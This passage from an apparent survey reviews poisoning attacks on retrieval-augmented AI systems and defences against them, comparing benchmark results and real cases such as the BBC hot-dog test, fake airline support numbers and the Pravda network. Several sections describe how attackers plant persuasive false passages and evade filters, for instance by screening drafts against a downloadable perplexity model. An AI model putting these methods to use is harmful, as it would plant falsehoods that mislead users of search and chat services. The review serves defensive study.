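With four supporting passages, the system can withstand one poisoned passage, but with only two, one poisoned passage is enough for a tie. Having only two may be common, judging by the CorruptRAG paper's count of supporting passages. Retrieving more passages helps only if they contain the answer. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that most questions had no more than five relevant clean passages in the corpus.

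The certificate covers any text the attacker might write, even if the attacker knows how the defence works, but only while the number of poisoned passages stays below the limit. PoisonedRAG's passages filled nearly all of the top five, far above any limit a vote among five passages could allow.

Cheng and colleagues nonetheless report that RobustRAG answered 53 to 63 percent of questions correctly under PoisonedRAG, compared with none for an undefended system. They don't explain how a vote could recover so many answers if nearly all the retrieved passages were poisoned. RobustRAG scored lowest on HotpotQA, probably because a reader model that processes one passage at a time can't easily combine facts from several.

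Giving the same passages to several models doesn't isolate the poisoned ones, because every model still reads them. Mohanty and colleagues had models from three vendors answer from one shared set of passages. Agreement between the models reached 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the attack succeeded almost every time. The researchers had expected their full defence, which included this panel, to hold as long as fewer than half of the passages were poisoned. But the attack succeeded on 13 percent of questions when one passage in five was poisoned, and on 42 percent when two were.

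### An attacker whose passages follow a pattern

Filters try to remove poisoned passages before they reach the model that answers the question. Two unrelated filters are called RAGuard. The one by Cheng and colleagues retrieves 15 passages instead of five and splits each in half. It rejects a passage if the difference in perplexity between the halves is unusual, if either half has very high perplexity, or if the passage is suspiciously similar to the question. The first two tests suit attacks that join two kinds of text, as PoisonedRAG does with its opening and body.

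Against the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, the system with this filter answered 97 to 99.9 percent of questions correctly on the three standard datasets. The filter wrongly rejected 2.8 percent of clean passages on Natural Questions and 9.9 percent on HotpotQA. Accuracy began to fall when the attacker planted more than seven passages per question.

The published description is hard to reconcile with so few false alarms. The filter rejects any passage whose similarity score is above the 97.5th percentile for 1,000 randomly chosen passages. The 15 best matches among 2.7 million passages should nearly all exceed that threshold, poisoned or not. The paper's theoretical guarantee has a related flaw. It assumes that poisoned passages are no more common in the search results than in the whole corpus, but attackers write them specifically to appear in the results.

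Cheng and colleagues also tested two attacks that they call adaptive. In one, GPT-4 wrote new passages to produce the target answer, and in the other, people rewrote the poisoned passages to resemble clean ones. The filter still worked, and on Natural Questions it detected the human-written versions more accurately than the originals. But GPT-4's prompt didn't mention the filter, and the paper describes no attempt to score drafts with the filter and keep those that passed. An attacker could do this, since the filter calculates perplexity with GPT-2, which anyone can download.

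Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, look for passages packed with words from the question and answer. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each passage and then calculates

density = (occurrences of words related to the question or answer) / (number of different words in the passage)

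If we count exact matches and treat "opened" as "open", the false lighthouse passage E has a density of 9/8, or 1.13, and the true passage A has a density of 7/12, or 0.58. The default threshold of 0.2 would reject both. Real passages are longer and usually have lower densities, but a short, direct statement of the truth can still look like an attack.

With GPT-4o as the reader, FilterRAG lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 86.4 to 3.0 percent. Accuracy was 77.3 percent, compared with 83.1 percent on a clean corpus. Edemacu and colleagues fixed the retrieved set at two poisoned and two clean passages, so perfect filtering would always leave the reader with clean evidence. They tested no other attack and no attacker who knew about the filter. Such an attacker could probably lower the density that the filter measures by placing the claim in a longer article, as CtrlGen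 does.

TrustRAG clusters the retrieved passages by similarity, then has a language model assess which ones to remove. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, it caught 92 to 98 percent of PoisonedRAG's passages but also rejected 55 to 69 percent of the clean ones. Even without an attack, it rejected 20 to 47 percent. Cheng and colleagues designed a competing filter, and they didn't test TrustRAG against an attacker who makes each passage look different.

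### Tracing the false answer

A system can look for signs that several passages promote the same answer, without removing any. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, TRACE. It measures how strongly each word in a passage affects the probability that the reader will begin a reply with a phrase such as "Yes, the answer is:". It then looks for influential words that recur across passages and repeats the measurement with each of these words in place of the phrase. If influential words still recur, TRACE raises an alert. The operator needs access to the reader's internal parameters to run TRACE.

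TRACE can also identify the attacker's target answer. In its most sensitive configuration, it did so for about 90 percent of attacked questions on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO and for more than 70 percent on HotpotQA. An operator could use that answer to search the corpus for other poisoned passages.

In a more balanced configuration, TRACE detected 88 percent of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13 percent of clean questions. If one question in 1,000 were attacked, TRACE would raise about 150 false alarms for each attack it detected. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a first check. Agreement between honest sources can also trigger false alarms. The false alarm rate was 39 percent on 17 clean questions for which at least three passages supported the correct answer.

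RAGForensics, the tracing method in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts after someone reports a wrong answer and uses a language model to find the passages responsible. Chen and colleagues compared it with TRACE on the same attacks, but they used it to screen questions in advance, which isn't its intended purpose. RAGForensics detected 85 to 99 percent of the attacks, and TRACE detected 95 to 100 percent. TRACE was also faster, but the comparison doesn't include false alarms. Chen and colleagues did not test TRACE against an attacker who knew about it. They exclude one-document attacks from its scope because TRACE needs the same words to recur in several passages.

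### An attacker with one influential passage

The other defence called RAGuard is better suited to a single poisoned passage. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, have the reader answer once from all the retrieved passages and then again with each passage left out in turn. Passage i receives the score

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔHᵢ is how much the reader's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed. The system discards the passage with the highest score. With five passages, this takes six calls to the reader before the final answer.

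In the lighthouse example, suppose the reader receives E, A and C and answers 1902. Without E, it answers 1887. If only A or only C is removed, it still answers 1902, so the system discards E. But if the attacker plants a second passage giving 1902, removing either planted passage alone doesn't change the answer. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose removing passages repeatedly, but they report no results for that version. The filter can also discard a true passage if it is the only one with the answer.

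InceptionRAG might be easier to stop this way, because removing either of its two documents would break the deduction. Kumar and colleagues did not test this.

Kumar and colleagues used a model to rewrite genuine passages into poisoned ones, so their passages resemble those produced by Revise. The defence reduced the attack success rate to zero on Natural Questions, but the attack had succeeded on only 2.9 to 10.1 percent of questions without it, and each condition included only 33 to 190 questions that could be attacked. They also trained the retriever to rank poisoned passages lower, but with 10 percent of the data poisoned, this alone only reduced the success rate from 10.1 to 7.2 percent. They did not test PoisonedRAG or an attacker who knew about the filter.

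### An attacker who knows the filter

Mohanty and colleagues tested their own defence, TriShieldRAG, against an attacker who knew how it worked. TriShieldRAG screens documents as they enter the corpus, ranks retrieved passages partly by how trustworthy their source is, and compares answers from three models. On the full Natural Questions corpus, it lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 79 to 1 percent.

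The researchers then left out the copied question at the start of each poisoned document and added a plausible title. They didn't change the false claim or use the retriever's parameters. All 500 documents they tested passed the first screen, and the other two layers did little to stop them. The attack succeeded on 62 percent of Natural Questions items with the defence and 56 percent without it. On HotpotQA, it succeeded on 85 percent with the defence and 86 percent without it.

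The screen still made the attack somewhat harder on Natural Questions. The attacker had to drop the copied question, which had probably helped with retrieval, and the success rate without a defence fell from 79 to 56 percent. But the fall from 79 to 1 percent in the first test happened mostly because PoisonedRAG's standard format is easy to recognise.

### The defences compared

In the table, "many documents" means about five per question, as in PoisonedRAG. The revised article is a copy added alongside the original, except in the test of rephrased questions, where revised pages replaced the originals. "Likely" marks a judgment based on how the defence works rather than a test result.

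| Defence | Many documents | One document | Revised real article | Unknown question | Tested on an attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Untested | Small gain for CtrlGen, none for Reit | Small loss | Untested | No |
| Voting among groups | Likely fails if they reach most groups | Recovers 40–46% of the loss | Recovers 34% of the loss | Untested | No |
| Rephrased questions | Likely fails if more than five repeat the false answer | Likely helps if other sources state the fact | Partial recovery | Likely weak if passages cover the topic | No |
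| RobustRAG | No guarantee above the limit | Guarantee requires enough genuine support | Same limit | Same limit | Covered by the proof, below the limit |
| Perplexity and similarity filter (Cheng) | Strong up to seven passages | Untested | Likely weak | Strong against a trigger attack | Rewritten passages only |
| FilterRAG | Strong when half the passages are clean | Untested | Likely weak | Untested | No |
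| TrustRAG | Catches most but rejects many clean passages | Likely weak | Likely weak | Catches a trigger attack but rejects many clean passages | Not in Cheng's tests |
| TRACE | Detects 88%, with 13% false alarms | Outside its scope | Likely weak | Untested | No |
| Leave-one-out filter (Kumar) | Likely fails if they agree | Strong in a small test | Strong in a small test | Untested | No |
| TriShieldRAG | Attack success falls from 79% to 1% | 13% attack success | Untested | Untested | Yes, 62% attack success |

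## Why do success rates for the same attack differ so much between studies?

Zou and colleagues tested the black-box version of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions (NQ). It succeeded on 97 percent of target questions with PaLM 2 as the reader and averaged 94 percent across eight readers. Zhang and colleagues later ran the same code in their benchmark of poisoning attacks and measured 62 percent. After they added five correct passages per question to the corpus, the rate fell to 11 percent.

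A success rate depends on the other documents in the corpus, the models, the retrieval settings and the scoring rule as well as on the attack, so these figures don't contradict each other. Changing any one of those conditions can alter the rate by more than switching to a different attack would.

### How the benchmark works

Zhang and colleagues' RAG Security Bench tests 13 attacks and seven defences on five question sets (NQ, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO, SQuAD and the yes-or-no set BoolQ). Each set also has two expanded versions with extra correct passages. By default, the system retrieves five passages with Contriever and answers with GPT-4o-mini.

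Earlier studies each chose their own target questions. The benchmark uses the same 100 questions per dataset for all attacks of one kind, and includes only questions for which the system didn't already give the attacker's answer. The results are averages over five runs.

The benchmark also classifies the attacks by what the attacker knows. None of the attackers has the reader's parameters.

| Attacks | Aim | Target question | Retriever's parameters | Contents of the corpus |
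|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box PoisonedRAG, black-box prompt injection, two versions of CorruptRAG | Chosen false answer | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| White-box PoisonedRAG, white-box prompt injection, AGGD (a faster way of tuning passages) | Chosen false answer | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Three versions of jamming | Refusal | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| BadRAG, Phantom | Refusal when a trigger appears | Unknown | Known | Unknown |
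| AgentPoison | Refusal when a trigger appears | Unknown | Known | Known |

This classification does not cover whether the attacker needs to know the correct answer or query the system. Both versions of CorruptRAG require the correct answer, and one version of jamming requires queries because it revises its text based on the system's replies.

### Adding correct passages to the corpus

Zhang and colleagues built the expanded versions by having GPT-4o-mini write 5 or 30 passages supporting the correct answer to each target question, then putting that question at the start of each passage. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

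| Attack | NQ | NQ, 5 added | NQ, 30 added | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, 5 added | HotpotQA, 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62 | 11 | 3 | 81 | 20 | 5 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64 | 15 | 5 | 79 | 20 | 5 |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 89 | 14 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a model (CorruptRAG-AK) | 88 | 50 | 20 | 99 | 47 | 12 |
| Instruction to give the false answer, white-box | 97 | 14 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 2 |
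| Instruction to refuse | 85 | 3 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The added correct passages displace the poisoned ones from the top five. Black-box PoisonedRAG had a retrieval F1 of 1.00 on HotpotQA. With five passages retrieved, that score is possible only if the attacker plants exactly five. On the medium expansion, five poisoned passages therefore compete with five new correct ones that open with the same question. If the retriever were equally likely to pick any of these passages, the poisoned ones would fill half the places, or one in seven when there are 30 correct ones. On NQ, they filled 48 and 19 percent, respectively.

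The correct passages also contradict the false ones once both reach the reader. In Zou and colleagues' tests, two poisoned passages out of five succeeded on 76 percent of NQ questions. On the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG's passages filled an average of 2.4 places out of five, but the attack succeeded on only 11 percent of questions. In the original NQ corpus, most questions had just one correct passage in the top five, so the reader had little evidence against the false claim. The comparison is only approximate because the two tests used different models.

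CorruptRAG-AK remained more effective than the other attacks. On the medium expansion of NQ, its passages filled 40 percent of the retrieval slots, a smaller share than PoisonedRAG's, but the attack succeeded more than four times as often. Its passages discredit the competing evidence. The template version's passages also do this, but they were rarely retrieved, with a retrieval F1 of 0.07.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators could protect a system by adding varied correct material to the corpus. Their test makes this look easier than it is, because the added passages open with the exact question, as PoisonedRAG's do. An operator would have to guess which questions an attacker will choose, and ordinary documents rarely begin that way. The 11 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for a well-documented subject on the open web. However, only 500 added passages in a corpus of 2.7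 million produced this change.

Extra evidence can also cause a defence such as TrustRAG, which filters passages by similarity, to lower accuracy instead of raising it. Under the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, TrustRAG raised the share of questions answered correctly from 13 to 60 percent on the original HotpotQA corpus, but lowered it from 64 to 57 percent on the medium expansion. The filter often removed every retrieved passage, including the correct ones, probably because honest passages answering the same question are as similar to each other as poisoned ones are.

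### The writer model and the reader

Both tests used the same corpus, so its size and content can't explain the fall from 97 to 62 percent. Google had withdrawn PaLM 2, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't repeat the original experiment exactly. They used GPT-4o-mini both to write the poisoned passages and to read them.

The success rate depends heavily on which model writes the poisoned passages. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62 percent of NQ questions when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages, 73 percent with GPT-4.1-mini, 79 percent with GPT-4 and 84 percent with GPT-4.1. Retrieval didn't improve, so the gain came from more persuasive text. GPT-4o-mini often failed to write a passage that produced the false answer, even after the maximum number of attempts.

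The researchers chose the weaker writer partly to save money. They estimated that the attack on NQ would cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4, and they had 15 datasets to cover. An attacker with only a few target questions doesn't have this constraint, so the attack's success rate in that setting could probably be higher than 62 percent.

Changing the reader had less effect among OpenAI's models. With passages written by GPT-4.1, success ranged from 81 to 84 percent across four readers. Other developers' models varied more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was markedly more resistant than the other nine readers in the benchmark, especially to attacks that try to produce an answer the attacker has chosen.

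All of these readers date from 2025 or earlier, so the benchmark has no success rates for 2026 frontier models. The difference between Claude and the others suggests that a success rate measured on one model family does not reliably predict the rate on another.

### Retrieval settings

The effect of retrieving more passages on attack success depends on what else is in the corpus. On the original NQ data, most attacks worked well however many passages the system retrieved, because the extra ones were mostly irrelevant. On the expanded data, retrieving more passages brought in more poisoned ones but didn't generally make the attacks more successful, because it also brought in more correct ones. On the medium expansion of NQ, however, both versions of CorruptRAG did better when the system retrieved more passages.

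The formula for comparing vectors can decide whether an attack works at all. Some systems use the dot product, while others use cosine similarity, which divides it by the lengths of both vectors:

cosine(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

When a retriever scores passages by dot product, an attacker who tunes a passage can raise its score by making its vector longer. This doesn't work with cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. On NQ, switching from dot product to cosine similarity cut Phantom's success rate from 97 percent of questions to zero, and BadRAG's from 81 percent to 35. Zhang and colleagues think the similarity measure explains why both attacks did so much worse in the benchmark than in the papers that introduced them. Black-box PoisonedRAG, which copies the question instead of tuning a vector, hardly changed, going from 63 percent to 61.

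The choice of retriever made little difference to PoisonedRAG on the original corpus, where its success rate ranged from 63 to 67 percent across three retrievers. The retriever mattered more when the poisoned passages had competition. On the medium expansion, the template version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 15 percent of questions with Contriever and 66 percent with Contriever-ms.

### What counts as a success

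Unlike Zou and colleagues, who searched responses for the target answer, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the response actually gave it.

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) shows that an attack's success rate can depend on how success is defined. When CorruptRAG-AK attacked a standard system, about 92 percent of the responses conveyed the false answer, close to the 95 percent that the original CorruptRAG study had found by matching text. But Korn counted a success only if the response also failed to give the correct answer, which lowered the rate to 83.0 percent. The model that Korn used as a judge also made mistakes. It sorted responses into seven categories and agreed with human labels on 86.5 percent of a sample of 384.

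Refusals can also inflate an attack's success rate. With the retriever ANCE, the benchmark reports that Phantom succeeded on 35 percent of NQ questions, even though its retrieval F1 was 0.00. The reader must have refused those questions without seeing a poisoned passage. Zhang and colleagues mention that adding a trigger to a question often made the model reply that it didn't know, so the trigger itself may have caused these refusals.

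### How the system is built

Most attack papers test a system that searches once and answers once. Korn compared this standard design with three others, using GPT-5-mini throughout:

- An agentic system decides for itself what to search for, and can search again or open a particular document.
- A debate system gives each of ten retrieved passages to a separate instance of the model. The instances argue over several rounds, and another instance writes the final answer.
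- A recursive system receives every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600. It writes code to search and compare them, and can call itself on smaller portions.

The attacker planted one passage per question, either an ordinary false passage or one written with CorruptRAG-AK. Korn used 921 NQ questions for which a correct passage ranked in the top ten, so the reader always had some true evidence. The success rates below cover only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack and for which it received the planted passage.

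| System | Accuracy without an attack (%) | Success of an ordinary false passage (%) | Success of CorruptRAG-AK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0 | 49.3 | 81.9 |
| Agentic | 92.4 | 14.9 | 43.8 |
| Debate | 56.6 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| Recursive | 91.5 | 16.1 | 24.4 |

The agentic system cut the success of CorruptRAG-AK by almost half, but its median response time was 11.0 seconds instead of 6.4. The recursive system was the most resistant but took 79.5 seconds. It also received far more correct text than the others, so the result doesn't show how much its reasoning method contributed. The debate system gave no definite answer to 41.4 percent of questions even without an attack. Korn's version differs from the original design, MADAM-RAG, so other debate systems may not share its weakness.

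Korn also asked whether CorruptRAG-AK beats an ordinary false passage because the retriever returns it more often or because its wording is more persuasive. To separate the two, Korn compared success rates on the questions for which the system received the false passage in both tests. Any gap on those questions must come from the wording, and retrieval accounts for the rest of the overall gap. Wording accounted for 32.2 of the 50.2 points in the standard system and 30.2 of the 34.5 points in the agentic system. Of the agentic system's wrong answers, 63 percent repeated phrases typical of the attack, such as "outdated" or "latest data", compared with 34 percent of the standard system's. Searching again evidently doesn't help much once the model has accepted the claim that the other sources are out of date.

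A system can also avoid poisoned passages by searching less. FLARE, one of six more advanced designs in the benchmark, first drafts an answer from the model's memory and searches only if the model assigns that draft a low probability. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 11 percent of NQ questions against FLARE, compared with 48 to 70 percent against the other five. But searching less lowers accuracy when the corpus is good. With 30 correct passages added per question, FLARE answered 77 percent correctly under attack, compared with 89 percent for the standard system. FLARE's approach would also be of little use for a company's internal files, which the model has never seen.

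The attacks also succeed less often in conversations. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write five-turn dialogues that end in a short version of the target question, with pronouns in place of names. The system rewrites that last question to make sense alone, then searches with the new wording. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62 to 44 percent, largely because the retriever returned fewer of its passages. The success rate of planted instructions fell from 94 to 17 percent, probably because they tell the answering model what to say when someone asks one exact question.

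### Several attackers at once

Poisoned passages may also compete with each other. A question about an election or a popular product could attract several attackers who each want a different false answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated this competition with seven attack methods on NQ and MS-MARCO in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

In each round, at least two attackers poison the same question. The researchers repeat the round with every possible assignment of false answers to attackers, so that no method benefits from an easier answer. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from head-to-head results. It gives each attacker i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

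P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

| Attack | Success alone (%) | Success with rivals (%) | Strength θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2 | 57.7 | 1.69 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84.2 | 12.3 | 0.11 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 73.8 | 7.6 | −0.23 |

With these strengths, GASLITE would beat black-box PoisonedRAG about 87 percent of the time. But the simulation stops once the ranking is stable, so the strengths are more reliable for ranking the attacks than for calculating exact odds.

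Chen and colleagues found that how well an attack worked by itself was a poor predictor of how well it worked against rival attacks. The AdvDecoding attack succeeded on 49.0 percent of questions by itself, well below black-box PoisonedRAG, but beat PoisonedRAG when the two competed directly.

Knowing the retriever's parameters also matters more when attackers compete. In Zou and colleagues' tests, this knowledge added almost nothing. Against rivals, black-box PoisonedRAG's retrieval F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.10, while GASLITE, which tunes its passages to the retriever, stayed near 1.00. The paper's figures for GASLITE aren't entirely consistent, since in a separate test with four attackers its F1 was about 0.2, though its success rate remained above 80 percent.

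A low success rate for one attacker, such as one using PoisonedRAG, doesn't mean that the user gets the right answer, because the system may give a rival attacker's false answer instead.

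## Which of these attackers appear on the open web?

An attacker on the open web can only publish a page and hope that an AI search service, which searches the web and writes an answer, finds it and repeats its claim. They can't add a passage directly to the service's corpus. Most cases reported so far fit this description, and there is no sign that anyone involved had access to the parameters of a retriever or reader.

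### What laboratory studies leave out

Several things have to happen before a published page changes an answer:

1. A website accepts the text, and its moderators leave it up.
2. A crawler collects the page, and a search engine indexes it.
3. The AI search service sends the search engine a query that matches the page. Services often rewrite the user's question or split it into several searches.
4. The search engine ranks the page above most others on the subject.
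5. The service keeps the page when it filters its sources, and passes on the part with the claim.
6. The reader uses the claim.

In laboratory studies, researchers usually skip the first two steps by adding the passages to the collection directly. Many also skip the third by searching with the exact question the attacker used, which favours attacks that copy the question. They then test ranking in a fixed collection, without the filtering a commercial service may apply.

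Publishing a page requires less access than inserting documents into a corpus, because anyone can open an account on a public website. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, point out that poisoning studies generally assume write access to the corpus, which is often unrealistic for private or curated collections.

### The BBC's hot-dog test

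In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested whether one web page could change what chatbots told people. He had been told that a blog post might be enough, he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. He wrote an article for his personal website ranking technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a made-up South Dakota contest. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating his ranking. Germain says in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the work took 20 minutes.

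The test shows that a single page on a little-visited site can get through all six steps. It doesn't show how often this happens on ordinary subjects, because Germain chose an invented one that nobody else seems to have written about. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed no search interest in the topic. The topic was a data void, so the false ranking had no genuine ranking to compete with.

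Germain chose the false answer in advance, as in CtrlGen, but wrote the article supporting it himself instead of using an LLM. He needed no technical knowledge of the systems.

Google now counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. It added this wording on 15 May 2026 and called it a clarification. PPC Land (2026) reported that the change introduced no new rules, and Gizmodo reported that the sentence had not previously mentioned AI. The change came three months after the BBC test, but the timing alone doesn't establish a connection.

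The policy gives Google grounds to act against a page like Germain's once it finds one, but it doesn't apply to other companies' chatbots. It also concerns manipulation rather than accuracy, so the new wording wouldn't cover a chatbot's hallucination that someone publishes in good faith, which is the kind of pollution GenRead represents.

### Publishing invented subjects on the live web

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a larger test on ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and several Chinese products. They first recorded which websites the services cited. Each service's 20 most-cited sites received 20.5 to 70.8 percent of its citations, and many of those sites publish posts by ordinary users. On 15 of the 22 publishing platforms the researchers tried, a newcomer could fairly easily open an account and post.

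They then published 27 posts on platforms that the services already cited. The posts covered an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an existing debate. Each post contained distinctive phrases or figures, called markers, that the researchers could look for in answers. Over the next seven days, 17.5 percent of 1,004 responses cited one of the posts and 7.5 percent contained a marker.

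The table breaks down the results by subject. The last two columns include only services that cited a post, starting from the day each first did so.

| Subject | Services that cited a post | Responses citing a post (%) | Responses with a marker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9 | 32.2 |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4 | 4.7 |
| Opinion on an existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8 | 3.5 |

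These percentages overstate the method's effectiveness because they cover only cases that had already succeeded at an earlier step. If the 1,004 responses were split evenly among the three subjects, about 5 percent of all opinion responses cited a post and fewer than 1 percent contained a marker. The weak result for the opinion fits the laboratory findings on thin evidence and added correct passages, but Liu and colleagues caution that the subjects also differed in other ways.

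In a second test, they published three posts on each of ten more invented subjects. Of 2,100 responses, 32.4 percent cited a post and 28.8 percent contained a marker, but for one subject no response did either.

Where a post appeared mattered more than the number of posts. In five matched comparisons, the post on a frequently cited platform always showed up first. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to show up at all, and 40 posts on a self-hosted website received no citations within a week. Germain succeeded with one page on his own site, but his result doesn't reliably predict how well other self-published pages can do.

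The researchers deleted their posts after 11 days, but some services kept citing them during the last four days of the test. Deletion is therefore less reliable on the web than in a corpus the operator controls, probably because search services keep older copies.

Companies already sell this kind of exposure under the name generative engine optimisation. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts, and within an hour the Chinese chatbot Doubao had cited one and repeated its markers. This single purchase shows that such a service can work, but not how often it does.

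The researchers drafted the posts in the main tests with ChatGPT and edited them by hand, much as a CtrlGen attacker might. They knew which sites the services cited but had no access to the services' internal workings. Their figures aren't attack success rates in the usual sense, because an invented concept has no true answer to displace and a marker can appear in an answer without changing its conclusion.

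### Adding a comment to a page that AI search already uses

An attacker can also add text to a page that search engines already rank highly. Zhang and colleagues, at Cornell Tech, studied this with deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. These agents often retrieved the same discussion threads and videos for related questions. User-generated content made up 17 to 23 percent of the URLs retrieved by three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink.

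The researchers posted nothing online. They intercepted the search results and, whenever a chosen page appeared, added about 13 words recommending a fictional product or business. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants, with GPT-4o-mini as the model inside the agents. The chance that a report mentions the fictional name is

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure)

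where exposure means that the search returned the altered page. The table gives each part in percent.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6 | 76.2 | 57.4 |
| Mention, given exposure | 50.6 | 48.6 | 37.8 |
| Mention, all reports | 30.7 | 37.1 | 21.7 |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 38 to 51 percent, the range in the middle row. Over all questions, the rate was 22 to 37 percent.

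Even these lower rates depend on assumptions that favor the attacker. The agents received search snippets of about 25 words, so the added text made up a large part of what they read from that page. On the real web, a search engine might choose a different part of the page for its snippet. When the researchers instead added about 130 words to three full discussion threads per topic, 18 to 31 percent of reports mentioned the name. They also chose the target pages by watching the agents' searches, although the attacker they describe has only an ordinary search engine. They did not test whether moderators would remove the comments.

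The results varied widely by subject. The agents readily recommended a fictional roadside assistance company in their reports but were much less likely to mention a fictional cryptocurrency. For two supplement topics, they rarely or never retrieved the target page.

After an early draft of the paper drew publicity, moderators of supplement communities on Reddit said people were already trying such attacks. Zhang and colleagues then simulated one on Co-STORM with 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts. The agent mentioned a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of its reports. The simulation does not show whether the attempts the moderators described succeeded.

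Commercial products may differ greatly in exposure. User-generated content accounted for 12.1 percent of citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 percent in OpenAI Deep Research. Either product may have retrieved more such pages than it cited.

Blocking the main user-content sites would stop the attack on those sites. The researchers argue that this reduces report quality, but in their test on Co-STORM the average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They acknowledge that the score may miss the value of first-hand experience, which is often why people consult these sites.

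### False support numbers

Scammers have a reason to influence AI search, since someone who asks for an airline's phone number may call whatever number appears. In December 2025, Aurascape reported a campaign that planted false airline support numbers on blogs, in YouTube descriptions, and on government and university websites the attackers had hacked. According to Gizmodo, the numbers then appeared in answers from services such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

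Aurascape sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits when companies worry about such attacks. It announced the findings in a press release that called the campaign the first of its kind that its researchers knew of. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* offers some support from another company, identifying one AI-generated summary that gave Apple Pay users a fraudulent support number. Neither result shows how often users see such numbers.

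An attacker who breaks into a university website gains more than one who publishes an ordinary page, because the false number appears under a trusted address. This attacker is closer to the one in laboratory studies who can edit an existing document. As in CtrlGen, the attacker chooses the false answer in advance, but there is no established evidence that a language model wrote the pages.

Help Net Security's *AI chatbot recommendations lure users to cryptojacking malware sites* reports that in April 2026 Microsoft found that some chatbots had directed users to malicious websites. The same campaign also manipulated ordinary search results, so the attackers may have been targeting search engines and reached chatbot users as a side effect.

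### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin material. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit for NewsGuard, a company that sells data on misinformation, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. The audit used 15 false narratives spread by 150 of the network's sites, according to the version in the AI Incident Database. They concluded that the network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, was deliberately targeting chatbots rather than human readers.

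*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reached a different conclusion. On 22 April 2025, the study put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

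The 34 answers citing Pravda all came from narrow questions. Five questions from NewsGuard's audit produced 14 of them, and five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories produced the other 20. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers concluded that chatbots cited Pravda because reliable outlets had not covered the details in the narrow questions. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions and scoring rules, and for treating answers that flagged a claim as disinformation the same as answers that repeated it.

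The two audits used different chatbots, questions and scoring, so no single difference explains the gap between 33 and 5 percent. Their explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. A data void can explain why a search returns a Pravda page, but not why someone published it. An attacker who relies on retrieval should do best where there is little competing evidence, so citations concentrated on obscure questions fit both data voids and manipulation, although the researchers expected successful manipulation to produce citations across all kinds of questions.

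The evidence of intent is weaker than the evidence that chatbots sometimes cite the network. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading their narratives could "change worldwide AI". This shows that someone had the idea, but not that the network's operators were acting on it. Members of the American Sunlight Project, the research group that named this tactic "LLM grooming", refer more cautiously to a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

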